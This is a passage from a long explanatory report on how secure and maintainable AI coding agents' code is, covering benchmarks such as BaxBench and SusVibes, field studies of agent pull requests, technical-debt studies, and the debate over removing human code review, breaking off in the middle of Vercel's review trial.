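*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a working program in 81% of these tasks, and a working program that withstood every attack in 60%. About a quarter of its working programs were therefore vulnerable. The researchers then used AI to create 40 new applications, with tests and attacks for them. On these, the same model scored 83% for working code but only 36% for code that was also secure.

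Stricter tests account for at least part of that drop. When von Arx and colleagues ran AI-written attacks on solutions to the original BaxBench tasks, they found more than twice as many insecure solutions as the human experts' attacks had. They checked all 71 new attack tests by hand and judged only one unsound. The original benchmark had made the models look more secure than they were, and even the stricter scores are upper limits on security, since nobody can try every attack.

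Even with fixed tests, the percentage of working programs that are secure can rise while their number barely changes. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), researchers gave a model security requirements for the 28 BaxBench applications. The secure share of its working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, and the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. In a similar run with an agent, the secure share rose from 70% to 83%, while the number of programs that were both working and secure fell from 16 to 15.

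Companies more often use agents to change existing software than to write new applications. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark of such changes called SusVibes. They searched open-source Python projects for vulnerability fixes, went back to the version before each fix, and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then had to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention security. The project's existing tests show whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the fix show whether it has the old flaw.

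SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code, solving 57% of the 186 tasks. It solved only 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one case, the response time of the agent's password check varied in a way that let an attacker work out which usernames existed, though nobody logging in normally would notice. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of working and secure solutions only to 15.1%.

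Zhao and colleagues included a task in SusVibes only if a person's code had worked but failed the security tests, so the original human-written versions would all score zero for security. Because of this selection, the benchmark can't show whether agents are worse than people, or how often agents introduce flaws in ordinary work. *SecureVibeBench*, with 105 tasks in C and C++, recreates the points at which vulnerabilities entered real projects, partly to make comparisons with people fairer. The agents tested on it also struggled to write code that was both correct and secure.

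### How newer models compare

The 2025 SusVibes scores are well out of date. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has tested newer agents on an extended version of the benchmark. The figures below come from its leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and from two articles on its site, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

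| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

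The secure share of working code roughly tripled between the oldest and newest models in the table, and models released since September may do better still. However, code that works but is vulnerable gets past a test suite. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such code on 39% of tasks (45.3 − 6.1), and the newer Fable 5.1 did so on 50%, because it produced working code far more often. If a team merges whatever passes its tests, a better agent could introduce more vulnerabilities on the same tasks, even though each merged change is less likely to be vulnerable.

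All the SusVibes fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs uses a language model to judge which solutions an agent recalled or looked up, and gives no credit for those. This lowered Fable 5.1's score for secure code from 41.3% to 37.4%, and lowered the score of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, from 46.4% to 32.4%. Opus 5 would otherwise have ranked above Fable 5.1, so their order depends on the language model's judgement. The lower scores are the better guide for a company with private code, since an agent cannot have memorised an unpublished fix.

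Veracode, another security vendor, reports almost no progress. In its 2025 test of more than 100 models on 80 tasks, 45% of the results were insecure, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the rate at 44%, but this is an average across more than 100 models tested since the programme began, so a much better new model barely changes it. The best of the eleven models tested for the 2026 edition, GPT-5.5, produced insecure code 32% of the time.

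Veracode also tested models without an agent's tools or any instruction about security. The agents in Endor Labs' tests could read the project and run its tests, and their instructions told them to follow good security practice. Veracode's result therefore suggests that developers who simply ask a model for code without mentioning security still get many flaws, but it is weak evidence that agents have stopped improving.

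The average also hides very large differences between types of weakness. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives pass rates of 87% for the choice of encryption method and 83% for preventing attackers from slipping commands into a database query. The rate was only 15% for stopping attackers from planting code in a web page and 12% for keeping false entries out of a system's logs. A company could use figures like these to decide which changes need a closer look. For example, a change that displays text from users would deserve more attention than one that chooses an encryption method.

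### Flaws in real pull requests

Benchmark failure rates apply to tasks that researchers chose because they are risky. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and 30 of them resemble SusVibes tasks. If 57% of those 30 were vulnerable, the same share as among Fable 5.1's working solutions, those tasks would add about 17 vulnerable changes a month, or 1.7% of the total. A model can therefore have a failure rate above 50% on a benchmark and a low one in everyday work.

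Studies of public code find low rates of suspected security flaws. Kraishan checked 8,933 pull requests in three programming languages, from December 2024 to July 2025. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The odds for agents were 0.63 times those for people (95% interval 0.47 to 0.85). Much of the difference came from passwords and other credentials written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

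This result favours the agents, but it has limits. Text patterns can find a password in the code far more easily than a missing permission check, so the method is weakest for flaws like the one in the shop. As in Kraishan's comparison of reverts, part of the gap could also arise because agents and people worked on different projects and tasks. Even if the rates are right, a team that replaced 100 human-written changes with 200 by agents would have 5.8 suspicious changes instead of 4.6.

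In the same data, Claude Code compares worse with people when suspicious patterns are counted per pull request than when they are counted per line. 9.5% of its pull requests contained such a pattern, about twice the human rate. But their median size was 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's, and the difference per line was negligible. A reviewer of one of Claude Code's pull requests is still more likely to have a flaw to find, and has far more code to search.

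Other field studies have no human comparison group, so they can't show whether AI-written code is more or less secure than human-written code. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 public files whose authors credited an AI tool and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, so the result applies more to code that people copied from a chatbot than to code written by agents.

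*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' "silent" pull requests, which projects accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That figure includes any pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another, so the share that introduced a flaw could be somewhat higher than 1.47%. A pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether the project accepted it. This may mean that maintainers weren't looking for vulnerabilities, but with so few affected pull requests it would be hard to tell.

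Agents' security flaws seem to cluster in a few types, which makes them easier to look for. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, picked out 675 security-related pull requests from more than 33,000 by agents. The same weaknesses recurred, including inefficient text-matching rules, commands hidden in user input, and access to files outside the intended folder. The sample shows that an agent can introduce one weakness while dealing with another, but because it includes only security work, it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary changes contain flaws.

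*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct field evidence about review. It covers code from the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Where review was shallow, AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files and projects. If this finding holds up, it is a strong argument against cutting review, because the damage would grow over time.

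There are two reasons for caution. Projects with shallow review may also have fewer maintainers, and so take longer to fix anything. Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to guess which code came from AI. They evaluated detection methods on human code from 2008 to 2010, before modern AI tools existed, and on recent AI-written code. A classifier that does well on that test may partly be separating old code from new, and would then mislabel some of today's human-written code as AI-written.

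### How existing code affects new code

An agent reads a project before changing it and can copy the flaws it finds there. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the agent to write the same missing code, and they differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The researchers then tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the vulnerability.

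Across five current models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice reduced the effect but did not remove it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure projects and 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

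The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need to consult the existing code. In 96 tasks where agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Old flaws therefore matter most when an agent extends an existing system, as agents at established companies often do.

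Twenty pairs of tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose places where a serious mistake was possible. But only the surrounding code differed within each pair, which is good evidence that it caused the difference in results. As with reverts, then, a good record in a new codebase is weak evidence about an older one. Once the team merges a copied flaw, the next agent can copy it again.

The choice of framework can have a similar influence. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application without specifying its security settings, then ran 33 attacks on the resulting applications. They attribute the differences in the headline scores mostly to the framework.

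### What reviewers and scanners catch

Sun and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise the flaws they had just copied. When asked whether their code contained any bugs, three agents identified the vulnerability in 64% to 76% of cases. Without that question, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A separate review step can therefore catch many flaws that an agent would otherwise leave unmentioned.

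This check still missed a quarter to a third of the flaws. The researchers tried it only on vulnerable code, where an AI reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about safe code.

A fair test measures both recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that are real. If an application has 20 vulnerabilities and a reviewer reports 30, of which 12 are real, recall is 60% and precision is 40%. Low recall lets flaws reach users, and low precision wastes engineers' time and may lead them to ignore warnings.

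*DeepsecBench*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, measures both missed flaws and false alarms when AI models search application code for vulnerabilities, and combines them into one score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 35.58, in the results Vercel chose to highlight. Searching a whole application is harder than checking a piece of code the agent has just written, which may be why the models look less capable here than in Sun and colleagues' test. A company also can't tell from a combined score whether a model mostly misses flaws or mostly raises false alarms.

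Newer models are getting better at fixing flaws that somebody has already described. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, gave Claude Fable 5 a task worded like a security test report, and the model failed all three attempts. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. The result is promising, but the project ran each task only three times, which is too few to measure a success rate.

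Human review misses many vulnerabilities too. Zhao and colleagues began with more than 20,000 fixes for flaws that had entered open-source projects despite whatever checks those projects had. The experts who wrote the original BaxBench attacks missed more than half of the insecure solutions later found with AI-written attacks. Ong and Vikati point out that Claude Mythos Preview has found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code.

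This evidence leaves out the flaws that human reviewers stopped, so it can't show what share they catch. A company can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known flaws in some pull requests, counting how many they report, and making sure nobody can merge the ones they miss. It could also give the same pull requests to an AI reviewer. Using both people and AI will catch more flaws than either alone if they miss different ones, but if they miss the same ones, human review adds less security than the company is paying for.

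Reviewing AI-written code for security flaws can be expensive. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) calculates the cost for Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' benchmark. The run cost $672 and produced 156 working changes, of which 67 were secure, so each secure change cost about $10. But the tests don't show which 67 are secure, so somebody has to read all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review costs $7,800, which raises the cost of each secure change to about $126.

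Haynes assumed the half hour rather than measuring it, and the calculation holds only if reviewers can recognise every flaw in that time. The benchmark is also full of risky changes, so reviewers who read everything in a company's ordinary work would find far fewer flaws per hour. A company could reduce the reviewing time by having people read only the changes that affect logins, permissions, or input from users. They would read the shop's order page only if whoever sorted the changes realised that looking up an order involves a permission.

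## Tracking rework and technical debt

A change can work correctly, contain no security flaw, and still make later changes slower. Suppose the agent that built the shop's order page had to display a delivery date. The shop already had code for formatting dates, but the agent wrote its own, and other agents later did the same for the confirmation email and the returns form. Customers see the right dates, but when the shop starts selling in a country that writes dates differently, someone has to find and change four pieces of code instead of one.

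Technical debt is weaknesses in code that make later changes slower or riskier, and it often leads to rework. For example, if a developer updates three of four date formats and misses the last, the team needs another pull request to correct it.

### How rework raises the merge count

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a month, of which 90 each complete a new piece of work and 10 are rework. If rework grows to 30% of merges while the team still completes 90 new pieces of work, it merges 90 / 0.7 ≈ 129 pull requests a month. The dashboard then shows a 29% gain, although users receive no more than before.

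Technical debt can also lower the number of merges, because each change takes longer in tangled code. The count can therefore rise, fall or stay level while debt grows, so a company has to measure debt and rework separately.

A common measure of rework is churn, the share of new code that is soon rewritten or deleted. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, compared churn in code by people and by five coding agents, using merged pull requests opened on public GitHub projects between June and August 2025. They sampled 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people, then checked what had become of the code three days, one week and three weeks later.

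After three days, nearly half of people's commits had no added lines changed. The share was lower for every agent at all three time points. Agents' code also had higher churn, especially Claude Code's, and most of the rewriting happened within the first few days.

The differences were statistically significant but small. If someone paired an agent's commit with a person's at random, the person's would have the higher share of surviving lines only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the reverse. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with quality:

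- Larger changes are less likely to survive whole. The median pull request in these data changed about 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. If every line had a 99.5% chance of surviving, a 60-line change would survive intact 74% of the time and a 376-line change 15% of the time.
- The churn rate includes new lines in the same files, so a team that builds a second feature on top of the first will appear to be redoing its work.
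- The researchers followed the first commit in each pull request, which the agent wrote before any review. Some of the early rewriting may be corrections that reviewers asked for, in which case part of the churn came from review doing its job.

A company can avoid the last problem by measuring churn from the merge instead of the first commit. Reading a sample of the rewritten lines also helps, because the churn rate doesn't show whether developers were fixing a bug, reformatting code or responding to a customer's new request.

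### What the debt measures count

Nobody can count technical debt directly, since the extra work it causes appears only when someone tries to change the code. Researchers instead count features of the code that tend to make changes harder. Many use SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible faults that match the program's rules | Whether a warning is correct or matters, and bad design that breaks no rule |
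| Cognitive complexity | Branches, loops and nesting that make code hard to follow | Whether the names make sense and whether the task needed such complicated code |
| Duplicated-line density | The share of lines in repeated blocks | Short repeats, and code that does the same job in different words |
| Code survival | The share of added lines still unchanged after a set time | Why lines changed, and whether the others are good or nobody has looked at them |

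SonarQube would probably miss the shop's four date formats. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that SonarQube usually counts a block as a duplicate only if at least 10 consecutive statements or 100 words and symbols match. If four agents each wrote a few lines in their own way, the duplication score would not change.

Researchers usually report warnings and complexity as totals for a whole project, so both rise when the project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. All these measures also miss poor overall design, missing documentation and code that nobody on the team understands any more.

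### Cursor in open-source projects

He et al. made the most detailed estimates of how a project's technical debt changes after it adopts an AI tool. (This study is separate from the one of the company with the merge target.) They searched GitHub for files containing instructions for Cursor and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. This gave them 806 projects with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects without such files that had the same main programming language and similar age, activity and growth over the previous six months.

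They then used difference-in-differences on monthly data up to August 2025. They estimated what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor by looking at projects that were not using it at the time, including those that adopted it later.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made 14.5% more commits, and after that there was no significant gain. Two measures of technical debt rose and stayed up. Over all the months after adoption, static-analysis warnings averaged 30% higher than predicted and cognitive complexity averaged 41.6% higher. (The 41.6% is from the paper's results table; its discussion also gives 25%.) Duplication did not change significantly.

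Debt increased more in projects where the people who edited Cursor's instructions made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increase. The increase was smaller in very active projects. Developers in the comparison projects may have used Copilot or a chatbot, so the estimates compare Cursor with normal practice at the time, not with work without AI.

The 30% rise in warnings came mostly from additional code, not from code that was worse line for line. When the researchers controlled more strictly for how each project had grown, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. A team with more code of the same standard still has more to maintain, but it could ask whether it needs all the new code before it tries to improve how the agent writes.

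### Whether debt caused the slowdown

To test whether debt slows a project down later, He and colleagues modelled the lines a project adds in a month as a function of its complexity the month before. Slow months can also affect complexity, so they used values from two and three months earlier to isolate the effect in one direction. In simplified form, with logarithms as in their main analysis:

ln(lines added next month) = 1.044 × (1 if the project uses Cursor) − 0.718 × ln(complexity) + other terms

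If complexity doubles, the model predicts 2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61 times as many new lines, a 39% fall. A similar model for warnings has a coefficient of −0.588, which implies a 33% fall if warnings double. The paper's text gives larger falls, 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't seem to follow from the coefficients in its table.

Complexity actually rose by 41.6%. By the model's estimate, that reduced new lines by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 ≈ 0.78), a substantial reduction but far too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. With complexity and the other terms held constant, the estimated effect of Cursor itself is e^1.044, or about 2.8 times as many lines. Complexity would have had to reach more than four times its original level to cancel that out.

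The researchers also doubt that debt alone explains the slowdown. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated when it struggled with harder tasks, and used it less or gave it up. The gain in output persisted in months when developers were still editing their instructions for Cursor, which supports this explanation. If they're right, some projects lost the extra speed but kept the complicated code.

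This study gives good evidence that technical debt grew and weaker evidence that debt reduces later output. It doesn't show that the debt from Cursor cancelled out the tool's gain, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI-written code slows teams down within two months.

### Autonomous agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies almost the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It dates adoption from a project's first agent pull request and includes only projects with at least ten such pull requests. Of these projects, 401 showed no trace of an AI code editor such as Cursor, and another 117 had used one before adopting an agent.

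The table sets their results beside those for Cursor; "n.s." marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
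| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% (n.s.) | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |

The paper reports about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity across the two groups of agent adopters. The separate figures for each group are more useful to a company that already uses AI editors, because projects that already used them gained almost no output from agents on average. By the sixth month, these projects were making about 35% fewer commits than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these larger, busier projects had already gained what they could from AI, and that coordinating the agents' work used up any remaining gains.

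Complexity rose at least as much in the projects that already used AI editors as in those where output jumped, which suggests that more code is not the only cause. But the evidence for this group is weak, because the group had only 73 comparison projects and its complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. The AI editors, or something else about these projects, may have started the increase.

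### Projects that write down rules for their agents

An average increase of 39% can hide large differences between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) revisited the same projects to see which ones stored instructions for AI tools alongside their code. An instruction might be to run the project's style checker before finishing, or never to write an unexplained number into the code. Of the 509 projects they could still trace, 273 had files with such instructions.

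Among projects that had not used an AI editor before adopting agents, complexity rose 53% in those without instruction files and 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 24% without the files and 14% with them. Commits also rose, by 38% without the files and 28% with them, so low agent use does not explain the smaller increases in complexity and warnings in projects with files.

If the files caused the difference, they would be a very cheap remedy, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

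- Projects with files had far more stars and pull requests, so their teams may also have reviewed and tested more thoroughly. They may have used better models too.
- In this group of projects, only 3.8% of those with files had added the first one before the month the agent arrived. A file can't have prevented debt that built up before anyone wrote it.
- The gap could be chance. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the two complexity estimates differ by 0.187. If they were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.14, too large to rule out no difference at all.

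Files added late could also make the benefit look smaller than it is if some teams wrote rules because their code was already deteriorating, since the group with files would then include some of the worst cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis, which a company could test by adding instruction files to a randomly chosen half of its projects before introducing agents. Even if the whole difference is real, complexity still rose by more than a quarter in the projects with files, so the files alone wouldn't justify less review.

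### Following individual flaws

Project totals include both AI-written code and other code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign of an AI tool, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. The researchers ran static analysis on the code immediately before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version.

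Of the 484,366 issues they found, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make working code harder to understand or change. Another 6.0% could make the program fail, and 4.7% were possible security problems. A typical smell was code that catches every kind of error and ignores it, so failures go unnoticed.

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits introduced an average of 17.5 each. A team could therefore find most of the issues static analysis can detect by examining the small share of commits it flags. This supports automating that part of review, though static analysis can't determine whether a change was worth making or fits the design.

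Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Older and newer issues survived at similar rates, 22.8% for those more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. This would make sense if developers fix most issues soon or not at all, though the older commits also came from earlier tools and different projects. Surviving issues aren't necessarily serious, and some issues may have disappeared without being fixed on purpose, because the researchers counted an issue as solved if its file was deleted. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the reported issues were real.

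Liu and colleagues decided against a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so any "human" sample would contain some AI-written code. Without that baseline, the study can't establish whether people would have introduced fewer issues or fixed them sooner, and the 22.7% doesn't measure the extra debt caused by AI.

### Who does the extra maintenance

The people who work faster with AI may not be the ones who have to deal with the resulting technical debt. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, which found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards and that this rework fell disproportionately on experienced core developers.

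A company-wide average can hide such a shift. Suppose eight junior engineers go from 10 merges a month to 15 each, while two senior engineers go from 10 to 5 because they spend their time correcting the juniors' work. The average on the dashboard rises 30%, from 10 to 13. The company may still be worse off if only the senior engineers could do certain work. It can check for this by breaking throughput down by experience and by asking senior staff how much of their week they spend on other people's code.

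The best experiment on maintenance found no added burden from AI-assisted code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked developers to add a feature to a small recipe-finding web application, with or without AI. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to other developers to extend with another feature, without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, the developers who received it should have taken longer.

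In an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, those who later worked on AI-assisted code were slightly faster than those who worked on code written without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their finished code also scored slightly higher on CodeScene's CodeHealth measure, a difference that was significant only when the AI-assisted code came from habitual AI users. Among the original developers, those who used AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median than those who didn't.

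This is strong evidence in one respect, because the study measured how long a real change took instead of counting code features that are supposed to slow people down. The second group of developers were randomly assigned the code they received, so differences among them can't explain the result. In the first group, the AI users did differ from the others, because the researchers assigned people to use AI only if they already liked working that way. But the AI users included fewer advanced Java programmers, which would be expected to make the AI-assisted code look worse.

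The result has limits for anyone deciding about agents:

- Borg and colleagues ran the experiment between October 2024 and January 2025. Participants mostly used autocomplete and chat tools, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.
- The researchers had planned for 256 completed tasks and got 151, so they could have missed a moderate difference.
- About half the participants took breaks, and many of the recorded times are their own estimates.
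- The instructions asked for code that was easy to read and maintain, and only solutions that passed the tests went on to the next developer. A team that is trying to double its merges may give its agents less careful instructions.

Borg works for CodeScene, but the completion times don't depend on its score, and they point the same way.

### Why the results differ

The experiment and the project studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Borg and colleagues compared AI-assisted and hand-written versions of the same feature, while He and colleagues compared whole projects, which could also grow. If AI-assisted features were as easy to change as hand-written ones but a project built 30% more of them, its total warnings would rise by roughly 30%, yet a developer working on any one feature would notice no difference. The 9% difference in complexity that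 remained after the stricter controls for project size is harder to reconcile with the experiment, though a single short task might not reveal a difference that small.

In the experiment, one developer built on one other developer's work, whereas dozens of changes accumulate in a project. The shop's four date formats become a nuisance only when somebody needs to change them all. An experiment with a single follow-up task could therefore find no harm from a habit that makes code hard to change after a year.

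The amount of code the tools wrote at a time may explain the disagreement better than the tools' age. Cursor could already edit many files at once, while most participants in the experiment worked in smaller steps. Age doesn't easily explain the difference because many of the projects adopted Cursor during the same months as the experiment, yet their debt rose. All of these studies predate the agents now in use, which may write simpler code or just more of it.

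The project studies also cover only open source, and half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three or fewer contributors. Companies might accumulate less debt, because many require review and have staff who test the product. They might also accumulate more, because employees may have to keep using a frustrating tool that a volunteer could abandon. If review keeps a company's debt lower, the lower debt doesn't justify reducing review.

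### If agents do the maintenance

Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is for a person to follow. If agents make most of the future changes, code that people find tiring to read might cause very few problems. He and colleagues themselves question whether complexity scores suit AI-written code that a computer can check mechanically. The experiment with coding-competition programs gives this view some support, since Claude Code broke messy programs only slightly more often than tidy ones.

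In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-assisted commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But the counting rules favour that result. A new smell counted only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, while an old one counted as fixed if it disappeared from anywhere in the file, including when the agent deleted the code around it. The margin is under 2%, so a small change in the rules could reverse it, and the fairest reading is that agents removed about as many smells as they added.

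The balance was worse for more serious problems. The same commits introduced about 1.5 times as many possible security issues as they fixed, and more faults that could make a program fail than they fixed. Agents may be good at tidying code while making it less safe. They can also copy vulnerabilities from existing code, and this kind of debt matters even if nobody reads the code.

As long as people have to approve changes, complex code makes each review slower or less reliable. A company might respond by dropping human approval, but its reasoning could then become circular, with complexity ignored because nobody reviews the code and review skipped because the code is too complex to read. That might work until an agent fails to fix an urgent fault and an engineer has to step in. Borg and colleagues call for research on a related risk, "cognitive debt", which builds up when developers put less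 thought into the code they produce.

A company can find out how much technical debt matters to its own agents by repeating the recipe experiment with agents as the later developers. It would choose a set of ordinary changes, prepare a tidy and an untidy version of the same code, and have agents make each change several times in both. It would then measure how often the changes work, how much they cost to produce, and how long a person needs to check them. If the agents do equally well in both versions but people take twice as long to check changes to the untidy code, the debt still costs the company money as long as it keeps human review.

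## Reading a trial in which human review was removed

Companies could keep complicated code from slowing down reviewers by no longer having people review it. A few have done this for part of their code and published the results. They report almost no harm, but they began with their safest changes.

### The case for removal

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost than people. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The four goals, which he takes from earlier research, are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. A person usually reads only the changed lines, but an agent can also read the rest of the project, run the tests and try out a fix.

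Monperrus also thinks having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. In his view, people can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve whatever looks right, and the queue grows anyway as agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review each change. Despite what his title suggests, he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

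Records from the web-hosting company Vercel support his view of how people review. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, looked at past pull requests in one of the company's largest repositories. People had approved over half of them without writing a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review "was already theater". The drift that Yu and colleagues found among reviewers of agents' code supports the same view.

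But when Vercel later made review optional for low-risk changes, people still reviewed 43% of them, and 70% of those voluntary reviews contained no comments either. People presumably read the changes they choose to review, even if they write nothing.

Monperrus's evidence that agents are good reviewers is also weaker than his conclusion requires. He ran no experiment, and the benchmark he calls the most direct evidence tests whether agents can solve programming tasks, not whether they can find faults in someone else's solution. The studies of AI review comments that he cites date from 2022 and 2023. Current agents are probably much better, but in Sun and colleagues' recent test, agents asked to look for bugs still missed a quarter to a third of the vulnerabilities they had just copied. Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, and suggests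 requiring several different models to agree.

### What else reviewers do

Monperrus lists team awareness as a goal but never explains how an agent would provide it. His goal-by-goal argument covers defects, style, security and knowledge. On knowledge, he says agents can explain a change and update the documentation whenever code merges. That would help people who look for an explanation, but review makes a second person read the change even if they weren't looking for anything. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and would need pair programming or mentoring to replace them.

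Two studies have estimated how far information could spread through code review. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) simulated that spread using review records from Microsoft, Spotify and Trivago. At the median, information could pass between two participants in less than five days. A replication, *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025), found that the best-connected participant in the Android project could reach 78% of the others within four weeks. Both studies estimate an upper limit and did not measure what anybody learned. Still, a company that lets half its changes skip review removes many of the connections through which information could spread.

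Most review comments are also about something other than bugs. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% were about defects and 29% suggested code improvements. Monperrus uses the same research to argue that review is a poor way to find bugs. That may be right, but it also means that a defect count would miss most of what reviewers contribute. *Where Accountability Lives* also cites research on three open-source projects, where the code with the least participation in review had more defects after release. Neglected code might get both less review and less testing, so this is only weak evidence that review prevented defects.

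Review also gives a second person some responsibility for the change. Farrag and Saber, who compared the documentation of four coding agents with the vendors' terms of service, point out that an approval shows only that somebody with permission approved the change, not that they understood it. Requiring human approval therefore guarantees less accountability than it seems to.

Dropping the human review requirement doesn't pass responsibility to the vendor. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that can evaluate them itself and record an approval. If a change approved this way fails, the company using Cursor is still responsible, and it may have nobody who can explain why the change was accepted.

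People may also write code more carefully when they expect a colleague to read it. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that engineers treat accountability in peer review as something like a social contract with their team. When a language model reviewed their work, they relied on their own professional standards instead.

### How Vercel ran its trial

Vercel's repository contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to have to approve every pull request, and they took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review.

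The company had a language model label each pull request as high or low risk based on its title, description and changed lines. High-risk changes affected logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes included styling, tests, documentation, code cleanup, and features that were still switched off. Any pull request that touched 100 or more files automatically counted as high risk. A person always had to approve changes to certain protected files.

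Vercel introduced the labels in three phases:

1. The model labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect on merging. Staff spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions until the labels were accurate enough by their own assessment of risk.
2. The model posted its label and reasons on each pull request, and engineers could report mistakes.
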